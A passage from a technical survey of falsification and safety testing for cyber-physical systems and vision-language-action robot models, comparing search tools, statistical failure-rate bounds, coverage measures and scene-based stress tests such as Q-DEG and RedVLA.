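It found a violation of AT1 on the first simulation in all ten trials. On other rules it did worse than random testing. On CC5, a more complex rule about the gaps between the cars, it succeeded seven times after about 251 simulations, while random testing succeeded ten times after 37. It has no entry for CC4 or CCx, two of the rules on which random testing did worst.

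In LLM-Falsifier, the tool from *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the language model proposes only one input per round, including the first, and each input takes one simulation. With GPT-5-mini and at most 100 simulations per trial, the tool ranked first on 14 of 21 specifications, counting two ties, against the 2025 competition tools in the freer format. On six of them, it found a violation on the first simulation in every trial.

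These wins vary widely in size. Three of the six first-try successes were on rules that random testing broke within 8 to 15 simulations. On AT2, LLM-Falsifier needed 1 simulation and FReaK needed 2.1. The result on CCx is more impressive, since LLM-Falsifier needed 9 simulations, FReaK 110, and random testing 338 in the seven trials that succeeded. For two of the other first-try successes, the F-16 and a magnet rule called NNx, the paper lists random testing with zero successes, but the organisers of the 2025 competition had not run random testing on either in that format.

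It never broke the steam condenser's rule, two of the gear rules or a looser version of the main magnet rule, which is harder to break because it tolerates a larger position error. It broke the main magnet rule itself in one of ten trials. The 100-simulation limit doesn't explain these failures, since FReaK broke all five rules in every trial with an average of 45 simulations or fewer.

To find out what helps, the team built the prompt up in steps, using the smaller GPT-5-nano:

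| Prompt contains | AT1 | AT6b | CC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| numbered inputs and scores only | 9 (25.2) | 5 (60.2) | 10 (12.0) |
| plus the rule and the signal names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (50.7) | 5 (59.0) |
| plus the outputs over time | 10 (1.4) | 10 (14.2) | 4 (49.5) |
| plus the moment that set the score | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.3) | 7 (29.0) |

On AT1, nearly all the gain came from adding the rule and the names. This is consistent with the reasoning the team inspected from an open model, which included the need for "high throttle and low brake". On AT6b, where the speed and engine conditions conflict, the big improvement came from feedback on what the car did. On CC5, the added context made the search worse.

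Names can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-5-nano broke NNx on the first simulation when given only numbered inputs and their ranges. Perhaps a language model's first guess tends towards the ends or the middle of each range, which is enough on some simulated systems. An optimizer that tried the corners first would be a fairer comparison than uniform random draws. Names also aren't enough on harder rules. With the same full prompt, GPT-5-nano broke CCx in one of ten trials, while GPT-5-mini broke it in all ten.

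The language models may also have seen these benchmarks in training. The transmission problem dates from 2015, and the competition's public reports include ATheNA's hint for AT1, which is in effect the solution. The paper reports no test for this. The steps above can't settle it either, because a language model would need the rule and the signal names both to recognise the problem and to reason about it. The failures on AT51 and AT54 are weak evidence against memorisation, since hints for both are equally public. A better test would swap the labels "throttle" and "brake", or use an unpublished system model. The competition's five synthetic models, whose outputs are called only $b$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, would also have been useful, but LLM-Falsifier's experiments left them out.

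Whatever the explanation, AT1 makes a weak case for automated search. Anyone testing whether a car can exceed 120 would try full throttle first, so a person designing a curated benchmark would include that case from the start.

### From gearboxes to kitchens

The F-16 problem has three adjustable numbers, the pacemaker five and the row of cars forty, and an optimizer can set each of them freely within its range. But a tester can't choose a robot's camera images pixel by pixel, because what the camera sees depends on where the robot has moved. In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2026) therefore search over the environment and let the simulator generate the images.

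In the test, a neural network steered a simulated car along a winding track, and each method searched for positions of three round obstacles that would make the car crash. Longer tracks made the search harder. The table gives the number of scenes each method tried before the first crash, averaged over 20 attempts.

| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84 | 182 | 240 |
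| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 193 | 211 |
| Bayesian optimization | 59 | 123 | 156 |
| Tree of altered scenes | 57 | 96 | 110 |

As before, guidance helps more when failures are rarer, and a guided search can do worse than random sampling, as the genetic algorithm did here. But the best method still needed a little under half as many scenes as random testing on the long track, a much smaller reduction than the tenfold ones on AT6b and CCx. Describing the scenes in numbers also took some work. For Bayesian optimization, the team had to fix the number of obstacles in advance and replace each obstacle's ordinary coordinates with its distance along the track and its closeness to the right-hand edge.

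The team's own tree method repeatedly picks a scene it has already tried, moves some of the obstacles, and reruns the simulation only from the moment the car's sensors would first register the change. This cut the simulated driving on the long track to about a third of what random testing needed. The method would save less simulation for a kitchen robot whose camera sees the whole counter from the start, because moving a cup would change the first image.

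Simulation time is a bigger obstacle. If a VLA rollout takes one minute, the 1,500 simulations in one competition trial take 25 hours, and ten trials of a single requirement take more than ten days on one machine. The competition models are deterministic, so results differ between trials only because of randomness in the search. With a VLA model, they also differ because the robot's behaviour varies.

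The failure rates also differ. At the rates Fan and colleagues measured on tabletop tasks, one in every four to six random rollouts of a VLA model breaks some rule. That is between the rates for AT53 and CC2, where random testing is hard to beat, and far from the rate for AT1. Any claim that a guided search finds a robot's failures efficiently therefore needs a random baseline with the same budget and a count of failed searches alongside the average.

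Meaningful names may transfer better than the optimizers do. Given a scene with a knife, a hand and a drawer, a language model could propose putting the hand between the knife and the drawer before the first rollout. Names would help less if the robot swings wide only when the lamp is dim, because the word "lamp" doesn't suggest that failure.

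## What tested cases say about untested ones

If a falsification search runs 1,500 rollouts of the kitchen robot without finding a violation, the tester learns only that the robot kept the rule in those 1,500 scenes. The optimizer chose those scenes and may have searched in the wrong place. Lidén Eddeland's doctoral thesis, *On Falsification of Large-Scale Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), describes a small system designed so that its robustness score leads an optimizer away from the violations. Random testing beat guided search on that system. Formal verification would show whether any violation exists, but many industrial designs are too complex for it, as Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues point out in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems* (2017).

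A guided search can find failures far more often than random testing does, so the share of its simulations that fail can't be used as a failure rate. On AT1, the competition's speed-limit rule, CRLFal averaged 31 simulations per violation, or about 3%. Random testing found no violation in 15,000 simulations, so the rate under random inputs is very probably below 0.02%.

### What clean random runs can show

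That 0.02% comes from a short calculation. If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent random test, it passes $n$ tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A robot that fails at least 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of completing 300 rollouts without a failure, so 300 clean rollouts support a failure rate under 1% at 95% confidence. A single failure among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a million rollouts requires 3 million clean ones, which would take one machine nearly six years at a minute each.

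The bound applies to use in people's homes only if the tester draws scenes in the proportions that the robot will meet there. In AT1, for example, the random tests gave every throttle setting the same chance, which almost never produces 20 seconds of full throttle. A driver joining a motorway may well produce it, so a car maker can learn very little from the 0.02% figure about how the car will behave on the road.

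The scenes also have to be independent. Running 20 scenes 15 times each produces 300 rollouts but samples only 20 scenes. If the tester chose those 20 at random and the robot passed every time, the tester can conclude only that fewer than about 14% of scenes reliably cause a failure. People choose the scenes in a curated benchmark rather than sampling them at random, so the tester can't use a clean result there to bound the failure rate in use, however many times the benchmark is repeated.

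If the oracle misses half of all failures, 300 clean rollouts support a failure rate under 2% instead of under 1%. Retraining the robot after a failure produces a new model, so the count of clean rollouts starts again from zero.

A guided search can still yield a bound on the failure rate if it starts with a random phase. If its first 100 cases are independent random draws and all pass, they support a bound of 3%. The 1,400 guided cases that follow don't tighten it.

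### Coverage

Testers who can't estimate a failure rate often measure coverage instead, hoping that a test set that exercises more of the system will also find more of its faults.

The simplest way to measure coverage is to divide the range of each condition into intervals and count how many of the resulting cells contain a test. With two conditions and ten intervals each, there are 100 cells. With 25 conditions there are $10^{25}$, and a simulator that ran a million rollouts per second would need about 300 billion years to test them all. Even testing every combination of just the two ends of each range would take 33.5 million rollouts.

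The problem is easier if only a few of the conditions matter. If a failure depends only on the hand's position and the lamp's brightness, and occurs in one of their 100 combinations, one random rollout in 100 will find it on average, whatever the other 23 conditions are. But it is hard to know which two matter. One algorithm in Lidén Eddeland's thesis estimates which inputs affect the score of each rule, then searches over only those. It can discard an input that matters only in a rare combination.

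Other measures give partial credit for tests that come close to an empty area. Lidén Eddeland describes one, a version of dispersion, that lays a grid over the space and averages the distance from each grid point to the nearest test:

$$c = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{j=1}^{n_g}\frac{\min(d_j,\delta)}{\delta}.$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of grid points, $d_j$ is the distance from point $j$ to the nearest test, and $\delta$ is the grid spacing. The result is 0 when every grid point has a test on it, and 1 when no test lies within one spacing of any grid point.

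Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests fill the space. It is the largest difference, across all boxes that start at the space's lower corner, between the share of the tests inside the box and the box's share of the total volume. With two conditions, each scaled from 0 to 1, four tests at the centres of the four quarters have a star discrepancy of 0.44. Four tests at the corners have 0.75, which is much worse, because a box that stops just short of the upper edges fills almost the whole space but contains only one of the four tests.

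Yet Lidén Eddeland found that corner tests alone can violate the requirements in many public benchmarks. Lidén Eddeland compared search methods rather than levels of coverage, but the results show that poorly spread tests can be good at finding faults.

#### Behaviours reached

Tests that cover the inputs evenly may still produce much the same behaviour. For example, a car can stay in third gear under hundreds of throttle patterns, and changing the lamp settings hundreds of times can leave a robot's path unchanged. Ernst and Fejlek (2024), in *Exploring Behaviors of Hybrid Systems via the Voronoi Bias over Output Signals*, therefore measure how varied the system's behaviour is.

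A score-guided search can miss a violation that exists. On one car rule, 12 of 50 CMA-ES runs, each started from a random input, found a violation within 2,500 simulations. Adding a second clause about the car's speed distorted the score, and none of the 50 runs then found a violation, even though an input that broke the original rule still broke the combined one.

Their own algorithm picks a random target behaviour, finds the earlier run that came closest to it, changes that run's input slightly and simulates the result. It uses no robustness score. An unusual run is the closest match for more targets than a run that resembles many others, so the algorithm tends to build on unusual runs. In their experiments, it was competitive with other falsification tools and solved some problems that had been hard for those tools. This supports covering behaviours more strongly than the corner tests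 support covering inputs, although the way the algorithm changes inputs might explain part of the gain.

The choice of what to cover also matters. The rapidly exploring random tree, an older method, is designed to reach every output value at every moment. Ernst and Fejlek give the example of a quantity that breaks its rule only if it rises above 6 and then falls below −6 in the same run, or the reverse. The tree may reach both values on separate branches and, once it has filled the space between them, does little to favour a path that connects them. Tests of a robot could likewise include every position of the blade and still lack a run in which the robot puts the knife down, picks it up again and swings it past the hand.

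#### Parts of the program or the rule

Software engineers commonly measure how much of a program their tests execute. A strict version, modified condition/decision coverage, requires tests in which each condition in a decision changes the outcome by itself. These measures work poorly for a VLA model because it does nearly the same arithmetic for every image. A single rollout therefore executes almost all of its code.

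A tester can also count the physical modes that a system has entered. Lidén Eddeland did this for Volvo's model of a dog clutch, a coupling with interlocking teeth, which has eight modes. The 25 tests that engineers had written by hand reached six modes, and 150 automatically generated tests reached four. Together the two sets reached seven, so each reached modes that the other missed. The team also learned that they had never tested one physical behaviour, the eighth mode. These figures don't establish that the combined tests would find more failures, because they count modes rather than faults.

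Safety rules need a similar check. A rollout automatically passes the rule limiting the blade's speed near a hand if the blade never comes near one. A thousand passes may therefore include only three rollouts that tested the speed limit. Counting those rollouts takes little work and keeps a null result from being misleading.

### Part-X and the failing volume

*Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) presents a family of search algorithms with probabilistic guarantees. The method aims to estimate what share of the input space breaks the rule, even when a search finds no failures. It divides the space into regions and fits a statistical model of the robustness score in each one, similar to the model in Bayesian optimization. Where the model is still too uncertain to classify a region as passing or failing, Part-X splits the region and runs more simulations there. The final estimate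 covers the whole space and has lower and upper bounds at 95% confidence.

It was the only tool whose entry in the 2026 falsification competition included such bounds. Khandait and colleagues publish the bounds without analysing them in detail, but the random-test results in the same report can be used to check them. If every input is equally likely to be tested, the share of random tests that fail is a direct estimate of the failing volume. The table compares the bounds with these estimates for the fixed input format. The random-test counts are calculated from the published averages, assuming that each unsuccessful trial used all of its 1,500 simulations.

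| Requirement | Part-X trials that found a violation | Part-X bounds on the failing share | Failures in random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0.056% | 0 of 15,000 |
| AT54 (holding fourth gear) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 7.7% | 10 of 479, or 2.1% |
| AT52 (holding second gear) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 10 of 741, or 1.3% |
| AT6b (speed at low engine revs) | 10 of 10 | 3.4% to 19.7% | 10 of 4,722, or 0.2% |
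| CC4 (gap between the last two cars) | 0 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 0 of 15,000 |
| CCx (all four gaps) | 10 of 10 | 0 to 0 | 6 of 8,380, or 0.07% |

For CC4, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero on the failing share. CRLFal and ForeSee each found violations in eight of ten trials, so that bound does not prove that the rule always holds. For CCx, Part-X found a counterexample in every trial but still put the failing share at zero. If the score changes continuously around a counterexample with a negative score, its close neighbours fail too, so the failing volume can be tiny but not zero.

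The zeros for CC4 and CCx might be due to failing regions too small to measure. That doesn't explain the zero for AT52, where more than 1% of random tests failed. AT6b has the opposite error, with a lower bound about 16 times the failure rate in random testing. The random-testing rates are each based on six to ten failures and could be wrong by a factor of two, which is far too little to explain either gap. Unless the two methods sampled different inputs despite the fixed format, these bounds are not reliable at their stated confidence.

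The settings suggest one reason. Part-X had at most 2,000 simulations, but its volume estimate used 10,000 evaluations (20 rounds of 500), so most of them must have come from the fitted models rather than the simulator. In the problem with five cars, each test has forty adjustable numbers, and a model fitted to so few simulations could easily miss a narrow failing region.

Khandait and colleagues say the method assumes only that the score is locally continuous. A robot that switches to another plan when a cup moves by a millimetre could make the score jump everywhere. A VLA model also gets different scores on repeated runs of the same scene. The bounds are on the volume of input space, which treats all input patterns as equally likely, including full throttle for 20 seconds. To turn a volume into a failure rate, the tester needs to know how often each input occurs in use.

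The volume also depends on how the tester describes the inputs. On AT51, a rule about holding first gear, Part-X found no violation in ten trials when it joined the throttle settings with smooth curves. With the same car and rule, it found one in every trial, after about 13 simulations, when the throttle jumped from one setting to the next. A search can't find a failure that its input format excludes, so Ramezani, in *On Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, investigated how much of the possible signals different formats can cover. A fixed list of inputs also fits a kitchen poorly, because one counter may hold three objects and the next thirty.

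### Likely failures and rare ones

A search can also take into account how likely a failure is. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) describes a reinforcement learning agent that controls the environment step by step. After each step, the simulator returns the likelihood of the agent's action and whether the system has failed, and the agent's reward depends on both.

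For example, suppose a person's hand makes an ordinary movement with probability 0.5 at each step and a sudden jerk with probability 0.01. A collision that takes ten ordinary movements has a probability of about one in 1,000. One that takes eight ordinary movements and two jerks is 2,500 times less likely. A search guided only by the distance from the blade to the hand might return either, while adaptive stress testing should be more likely to return the first.

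*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports using the method on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft system that warns pilots of collisions and was designed to succeed TCAS. The search found several categories of near mid-air collision, which the researchers passed on to the ACAS X team. They also compared the two systems directly, and the results made them more confident that ACAS X would be safer. The work became part of the certification case that led the standards body RTCA to accept ACAS X. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), deep reinforcement learning was more efficient than a tree search and found failures that were more likely to occur.

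Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, explain that an agent rewarded for likely events may learn to take only likely actions and never reach a failure. Testers usually prevent this by adding a hint, such as the distance between a car and a pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer replaced the hint with Go-Explore, an algorithm that returns to promising earlier states and explores from there. It found failures at a simulated pedestrian crossing in scenarios that other reinforcement learning methods could not solve.

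The overall failure rate can be much higher than the probability of the single most likely failure. One collision might have a probability of one in 100,000, while another kind can happen in a thousand slightly different ways, each with a probability of one in a million. The second kind is a hundred times more common overall, but a search for the single most likely sequence returns the first.

Importance sampling estimates the overall rate. The tester deliberately makes dangerous scenes more common than they are in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If scene $x$ occurs with probability $f(x)$ in use and $g(x)$ in the tests, the estimate from $n$ tests is

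$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is 1 if test $i$ failed and 0 if it passed.

Suppose a person reaches across the robot's path in one kitchen scene in 1,000, and the tester raises this to one in two. Each failure in a reaching scene then has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If 1,000 tests produce 100 failures, all of them in reaching scenes, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000, or one in 5,000. Ordinary random sampling would need about half a million tests for the same precision.

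That saving depends on the tester guessing correctly where the failures are. About 500 of the 1,000 tests had nobody reaching, and though none of them failed, that only puts an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate in such scenes, thirty times the estimated overall rate. A single failure among them would have a weight of nearly 2 and would raise the estimate elevenfold. The estimate depends just as much on the assumed probability that someone reaches across. If people do so in one scene in 100, the true failure rate is one in 500, and running more simulations will not reveal the mistake.

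Road traffic suits the method because researchers have large records of ordinary driving. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated vehicles around a self-driving car to make dangerous moves at critical moments, then weighted the results to correct for the added danger. The researchers used only safety-critical moments for training, since most driving contains nothing to learn from. Their evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. To test a household robot this way, a tester would need comparable records of where people put their hands, how they leave knives lying around and what they ask the robot to do.

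More recent falsification tools generally do not take likelihood into account. CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, rewards its agent only for progress towards a violation, so it may return an input that no driver would produce. Khandait and colleagues ended their 2026 report by encouraging other teams to submit probabilistic guarantees.

### Falsification at Volvo Cars

The competition problems are small enough to publish. Lidén Eddeland worked on falsification at Volvo Cars, where two of the models had 19,846 and 18,294 Simulink blocks, with 58 and 36 specifications respectively. Lidén Eddeland's thesis reports that the methods help find more faults early in development, but its overview doesn't name any of them. The models are also proprietary, so outsiders can't judge how serious the faults were or whether the existing tests would have caught them.

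The thesis describes the obstacles in more detail. A single simulation could take about a minute, compared with a fraction of a second for several public benchmarks. Suppliers provided some components as compiled files, which ruled out any method that reads the source code. Choosing an input format was also difficult, because too many parameters slow the search and too few can exclude realistic failures.

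Specifications were a problem before any search could begin. Lidén Eddeland (2019) states in an earlier thesis, *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems*, that a typical engineer in industry can't write rules in STL. The team therefore built a translator to convert requirements that engineers had already drawn in Simulink into STL, and it produced all 94 formulas for the two models. Many of Volvo's signals were yes/no values or fixed settings, which flatten the robustness score. New scores improved falsification on three Volvo specifications but applied to only one class of rule.

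Volvo's rules are secret, so Lidén Eddeland, Donzé and colleagues (*Industrial Temporal Logic Specifications*, 2020) rebuilt them in disguised form for the public car-transmission model. The largest of the 17 rules has 1,562 operators. With the easier settings, a mixture of corner and random tests broke the rules in 4.1% to 34.2% of 1,100 simulations. With the harder settings, the highest rate was 0.36%, or four failures, and at least one rule was never broken.

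Running a separate search for each rule is impractical for a company with dozens of them. Corner and random tests have an advantage because one simulation can check every rule. Lidén Eddeland found this simple baseline hard to beat, and adding more rules did not make it less effective. An algorithm that started with corner tests and then concentrated on one rule at a time did better overall on the difficult rules. Engineers at Volvo also found its sensitivity analysis useful as an overview of how the parts of a large system affect one another.

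## Experiments that search over physical scenes

To test a robot arm at a kitchen counter, an optimizer can move the objects, the lamp and the camera, or add something that shouldn't be there, whereas to test a car it adjusts the throttle and the brake. Several groups have tested VLA models on scenes varied this way since 2025. Most look for task failure, such as a carrot left on the table, and only a few look for unsafe behaviour.

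### Random scenes as a starting point

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built *VLATest*, one of the first scene generators for VLA models. It chooses the target object, the clutter around it and all their positions at random, and can also change the lighting and the camera. They call the method fuzzing, but it is random testing because earlier results do not influence later scenes. They generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and ran seven models on them, which took more than 580 GPU hours.

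Wang and colleagues counted task failures, and the models failed so often that no search was needed to find them. The best model picked up the right object in 34.4% of scenes. When the task was to put one object inside another, the seven models succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. Controlled changes were more informative. The researchers repeated the 1,434 successful runs with one condition altered, and 61.3% still succeeded with brighter or dimmer light, and 34.0% with a slightly shifted camera.

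They also measured how much of the table their target positions covered. Ten scenes covered about 10% of it, 100 scenes about 64%, and 1,000 scenes all of it. The same numbers of random points would fill 10%, 63% and practically 100% of a grid of 100 equal cells. The measure therefore reflects little more than the number of scenes, and it only weakly supports their conclusion that the test set was sufficient.

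### Learning where a robot fails

*FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) used feedback from earlier rollouts to guide its search. The robot had to pick up one of seven objects, such as a carrot, a spoon or a drinks can, and the search chose the object, its position and its orientation. After each rollout, a surrogate model learned which scenes tend to fail, using only the pass or fail results from all the scenes tried so far.

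They tried two ways of using the surrogate's predictions. The sorting method draws a batch of random scenes, ranks them by how much they differ from earlier ones, and runs the first that the surrogate expects to fail. The weighted method gives every candidate a score,

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,p_{\text{fail}} + (1-\alpha)\,d, \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\; i/N),$$

where $p_{\text{fail}}$ is the predicted probability of failure, $d$ is the scaled distance to the nearest earlier scene, $i$ is the number of rollouts so far and $N$ is the budget, here 200. At rollout 50 the prediction makes up a quarter of the score, and from rollout 170 it makes up 85%.

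Kanwal and colleagues repeated every search ten times on four open VLA models, including Nvidia's GR00T-N1.6 and Physical Intelligence's π0. The table gives the median share of scenes in which the robot failed its task.

| Model | Random | Diversity only | Best guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

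Spreading the tests out without predicting failures added at most 1.5 percentage points. OpenVLA failed almost everywhere, so guidance didn't help. On GR00T, guidance raised the number of failures in 200 scenes from about 71 to about 131. The paper's abstract presents this as a fall in the model's success rate from 64.4% to 34.7%, but only the choice of scenes had changed.

The 60 extra failures on GR00T seem to have revealed few new kinds, though the measure used is too coarse to show whether they were repeats. Kanwal and colleagues divide the robot's behaviour into bins and calculate the share that contain a failing run. That share rose only from 78.2% to 83.0%, but it had little room to rise, because all the random tests together, passing and failing, reached only about 86% of the bins.

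The sorting method found the most failures on GR00T, 131, but it produced at least one failure on only 84.8% of the objects, compared with 95.7% for random testing, because it concentrated on objects that were predicted to fail. The weighted method found about 126 failures and covered 97.1% of the objects, so a modest reward for distance prevented this narrowing with only slightly fewer failures.

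Neither method could have sped up the search for the first failure. The surrogate needs at least one failure and one success to train on, so the first failure always comes from the unguided phase. For a rare failure, that phase takes about as long as random testing. With pass/fail feedback, a surrogate can help find more failures near those already found, but it gets no signal from near misses.

The search also learns the mistakes of whatever judges whether a run passed. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026), an audit of the success checkers in simulated robot benchmarks, found checkers that passed failed runs and others that failed successful ones. Repairing them changed the success rates of models that other groups had already evaluated. Such a defect affects a fixed benchmark only where its scenes happen to trigger it, but a search for failures may keep returning to a region where successful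 runs are wrongly failed.

### Searching for failures that differ

Quality-diversity search is meant to prevent this kind of concentration by collecting many different bad cases instead of a single worst case. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied it to VLA models with a tool named Q-DEG. The search varied 25 numbers that set the positions of the objects, the position and angle of the camera, the position of the lamp, and the colours of the background and of reflections. If a change contradicted the instruction, for example by moving a bowl away from the plate it was supposed to be "next to", a solver moved the objects back just far enough to match the instruction again.

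Failures were much harder to find in the three models in this experiment because the models had success rates of 96.2% to 98.4% on the ten standard tasks. Each method had 3,200 rollouts, four for each of 800 scenes. Zhao and colleagues counted task failures.

Q-DEG sorts scenes by how the model starts to process them. It records the activity in the layer just before the one that outputs movements, compresses it to two numbers, and uses these to place the scene on a map of 10,000 cells. The two numbers retain only about half of the variation in the activity, so scenes that the model processes differently can share a cell.

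A scene's score is the share of its rollouts that fail. Each cell has a threshold that starts at zero, and CMA-ES, which proposes the scenes, receives the score minus the threshold. After each scene that scores above the threshold, the threshold moves a tenth of the way towards that score. If the search keeps finding scenes in one cell that each score 0.75, the first earns 0.75, the second 0.675 and the eleventh about 0.26. A scene in an empty cell that scores 0.5 earns the full 0.5, so by then the search gains more from the empty cell.

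Zhao and colleagues also ran CMA-ES without the map. Every near-copy of a bad scene then scored the full 0.75, so the search settled around a few configurations. On two of the models, it found about as many failing scenes as Q-DEG, but they were more alike. On π0.5, the model with the best score on the standard tasks, Q-DEG also found more failing scenes. Zhao and colleagues suggest that finding varied scenes helps the search reach unusual ones.

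The count includes any scene in which the robot both failed and succeeded at least once in four rollouts. A model that fails in 3.2% of rollouts has about a 12% chance of failing at least once in four, so nearly 100 of 800 unaltered scenes could qualify by chance. For the other two models, the figures are roughly 115 and 50 scenes.

Reruns are a better test of what each method found. Zhao and colleagues set aside a fifth of each method's scenes and reran the original models four times on each scene. The table gives the failure rates, calculated from the published success rates.

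| Scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Random, close to standard | 71% | 44% | 23% |
| CMA-ES | 72% | 54% | 45% |
| Q-DEG | 45% | 53% | 62% |

On π0.5, scenes from the guided searches were two to three times as likely to cause a failure as random scenes. On π0-FAST, random scenes caused failures as often as those from CMA-ES and more often than those from Q-DEG. A tester whose model fails easily can therefore start with random scenes, and guided search becomes worthwhile as the model improves.

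### How far a scene may depart from normal

The random scenes in the table stay close to the standard ones. Zhao and colleagues drew each of the 25 numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 2 centimetres for a position. They also tried sampling uniformly from each number's whole permitted range. The resulting scenes were so unlike ordinary kitchens that π0-FAST had none in which it both failed and succeeded. OpenVLA-OFT had 29 such scenes out of 800, and π0.5 had about 179.

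The two random baselines therefore sampled scenes either very close to normal or very far from it. CMA-ES starts with the same narrow bell curve as the closer baseline but can widen it, so part of its advantage may come from how far from normal it ended up. Random sampling at a few distances in between would show how much the feedback contributed.

Q-DEG gives a score of zero to any scene in which all four rollouts fail. Such a scene may be impossible, for instance because the camera can't see the bowl, and a single success would rule that out. Zhao and colleagues also wanted successful runs to use as training material. But the rule discards some serious failures. If a robot fails 90% of the time in a reasonable scene, there is a 66% chance that all four rollouts fail and the scene scores zero.

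They then fine-tuned each model on its own shortest successful run in each of these scenes. The largest gain was π0.5's on held-out Q-DEG scenes, where its success rate rose from 38.0% to 81.8%. The smallest gain on Q-DEG's own scenes was π0-FAST's, from 54.8% to 56.1%. Success on the standard tasks fell by 2.4 to 7.2 percentage points. On average across the standard tasks and all three sets of found scenes, Q-DEG's training data worked best for every model, but for π0.5 the data from plain CMA-ES was almost as good, with 79.1% success against 80.9%.

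To test outside simulation, the team built simulated copies of two real tasks, ran each search for 832 rollouts, retrained the models and gave each one 20 trials per task on a Kinova arm. The model trained with Q-DEG moved to the correct bowl more consistently than the others, which often went to the same wrong spot. A trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the correct bowl, whether or not the robot lifted it. The trials compared retrained models and did not replay the failing scenes, so they are stronger evidence for using search in training than for any particular counterexample.

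Other searches have varied different physical properties. Geometric Red-Teaming, by Goel and colleagues (2025), changes the shapes of the objects that a robot handles. Eva-VLA, by Liu and colleagues (2025), optimizes changes to lighting and objects without access to the model's internals. Kanwal and colleagues describe Eva-VLA as a study of tolerance to change, while a comparison table in the later RedVLA project lists Eva-VLA's goal as unsafe behaviour. These are different aims, since a robot that reaches for the wrong bowl in dim light has failed its task but may not have endangered anything.

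### Moving a hazard into the robot's path

In *RedVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to provoke unsafe behaviour by adding one hazard, such as a knife, a wine bottle or a book near a stove, to scenes that a robot normally handles well. They left the instruction unchanged. They then checked for specific violations, such as gripping the knife, knocking over the bottle, pressing against a drawer with more than 100 newtons, or putting the book on a lit stove. None of the listed violations involves a person.

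The first stage relies on people. A VLA model does the task without the hazard, and software marks where the gripper travels, closes and trembles. An annotator drags the hazard into one of these areas, runs the model again and adjusts the hazard's position until the violation happens. Each scene takes three to five minutes to build, and the researchers built 135.

The second stage is automatic and adapts the scene to the model under test. The model runs the task, and the program finds the point $\mathbf{x}^*$ where the gripper came closest to the hazard or, for a hazard that the robot should pick up by mistake, where it closed nearest to it. It then moves the hazard from its position $\mathbf{p}_k$ towards that point:

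$$\mathbf{p}_{k+1} = \mathbf{p}_k + \alpha\,\frac{\mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{p}_k}{\lVert \mathbf{x}^* - \mathbf{p}_k \rVert}.$$

The step $\alpha$ is 1 centimetre, and the program halves it whenever the move would push objects into one another. If the gripper passes 4 centimetres from a bottle and keeps to the same path, it hits the bottle after about four moves. The search stops at the first violation or after ten rounds.

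Of these experiments, RedVLA comes closest to a search guided by a graded safety score. For the rule "the gripper never touches the bottle", the distance between them is a natural robustness score, and the method reduces it step by step. But it uses only the direction to the nearest point and never compares scores across scenes, whereas an optimizer would. The violations themselves are binary. For the rule about the book on the lit stove, the distance from gripper to book is only a proxy for fire risk and may not fall as that risk rises.

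Across six models, the reported rate of unsafe behaviour ranged from 64.9% for OpenVLA to 95.5% for π0.5. These are unweighted averages over ten groups of scenes, though some groups contain 3 scenes and others 35. If every scene counts equally, the published figures give about 87% for OpenVLA and 96% for π0.5, a much smaller gap.

Most of the original gap comes from 14 scenes in which the hazard depends on two events in order, such as lighting the stove and then putting a book on it. OpenVLA broke the rule in only 23% to 28% of these attempts. It is also the weakest model at long tasks, and a robot that fails to light the stove can't create this hazard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models may be easier to lead into unsafe behaviour. Their results support this, but OpenVLA's lower rate does not mean that it recognises danger better.

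The robots were mostly working on the task when they broke a rule. Depending on the model, they finished the task and broke a rule in 36% to 64% of all attempts. They broke a rule without having touched any object relevant to the task in only 1% to 3% of attempts.

Another of their tests measured unsafe behaviour separately from task failure. In scenes without the added hazard, π0 completed 94.2% of its tasks and broke a safety rule in 0.5% of runs. When black rectangles hid parts of the camera image, its success rate fell to 31.1%, but its violation rate rose only to 3.8%. A search rewarded for task failure would therefore have favoured the black rectangles, even though they led to few violations. With a hazard in the scene and a clear camera image, the violation rate reached 93.2%.

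### What placement achieved and what optimization added

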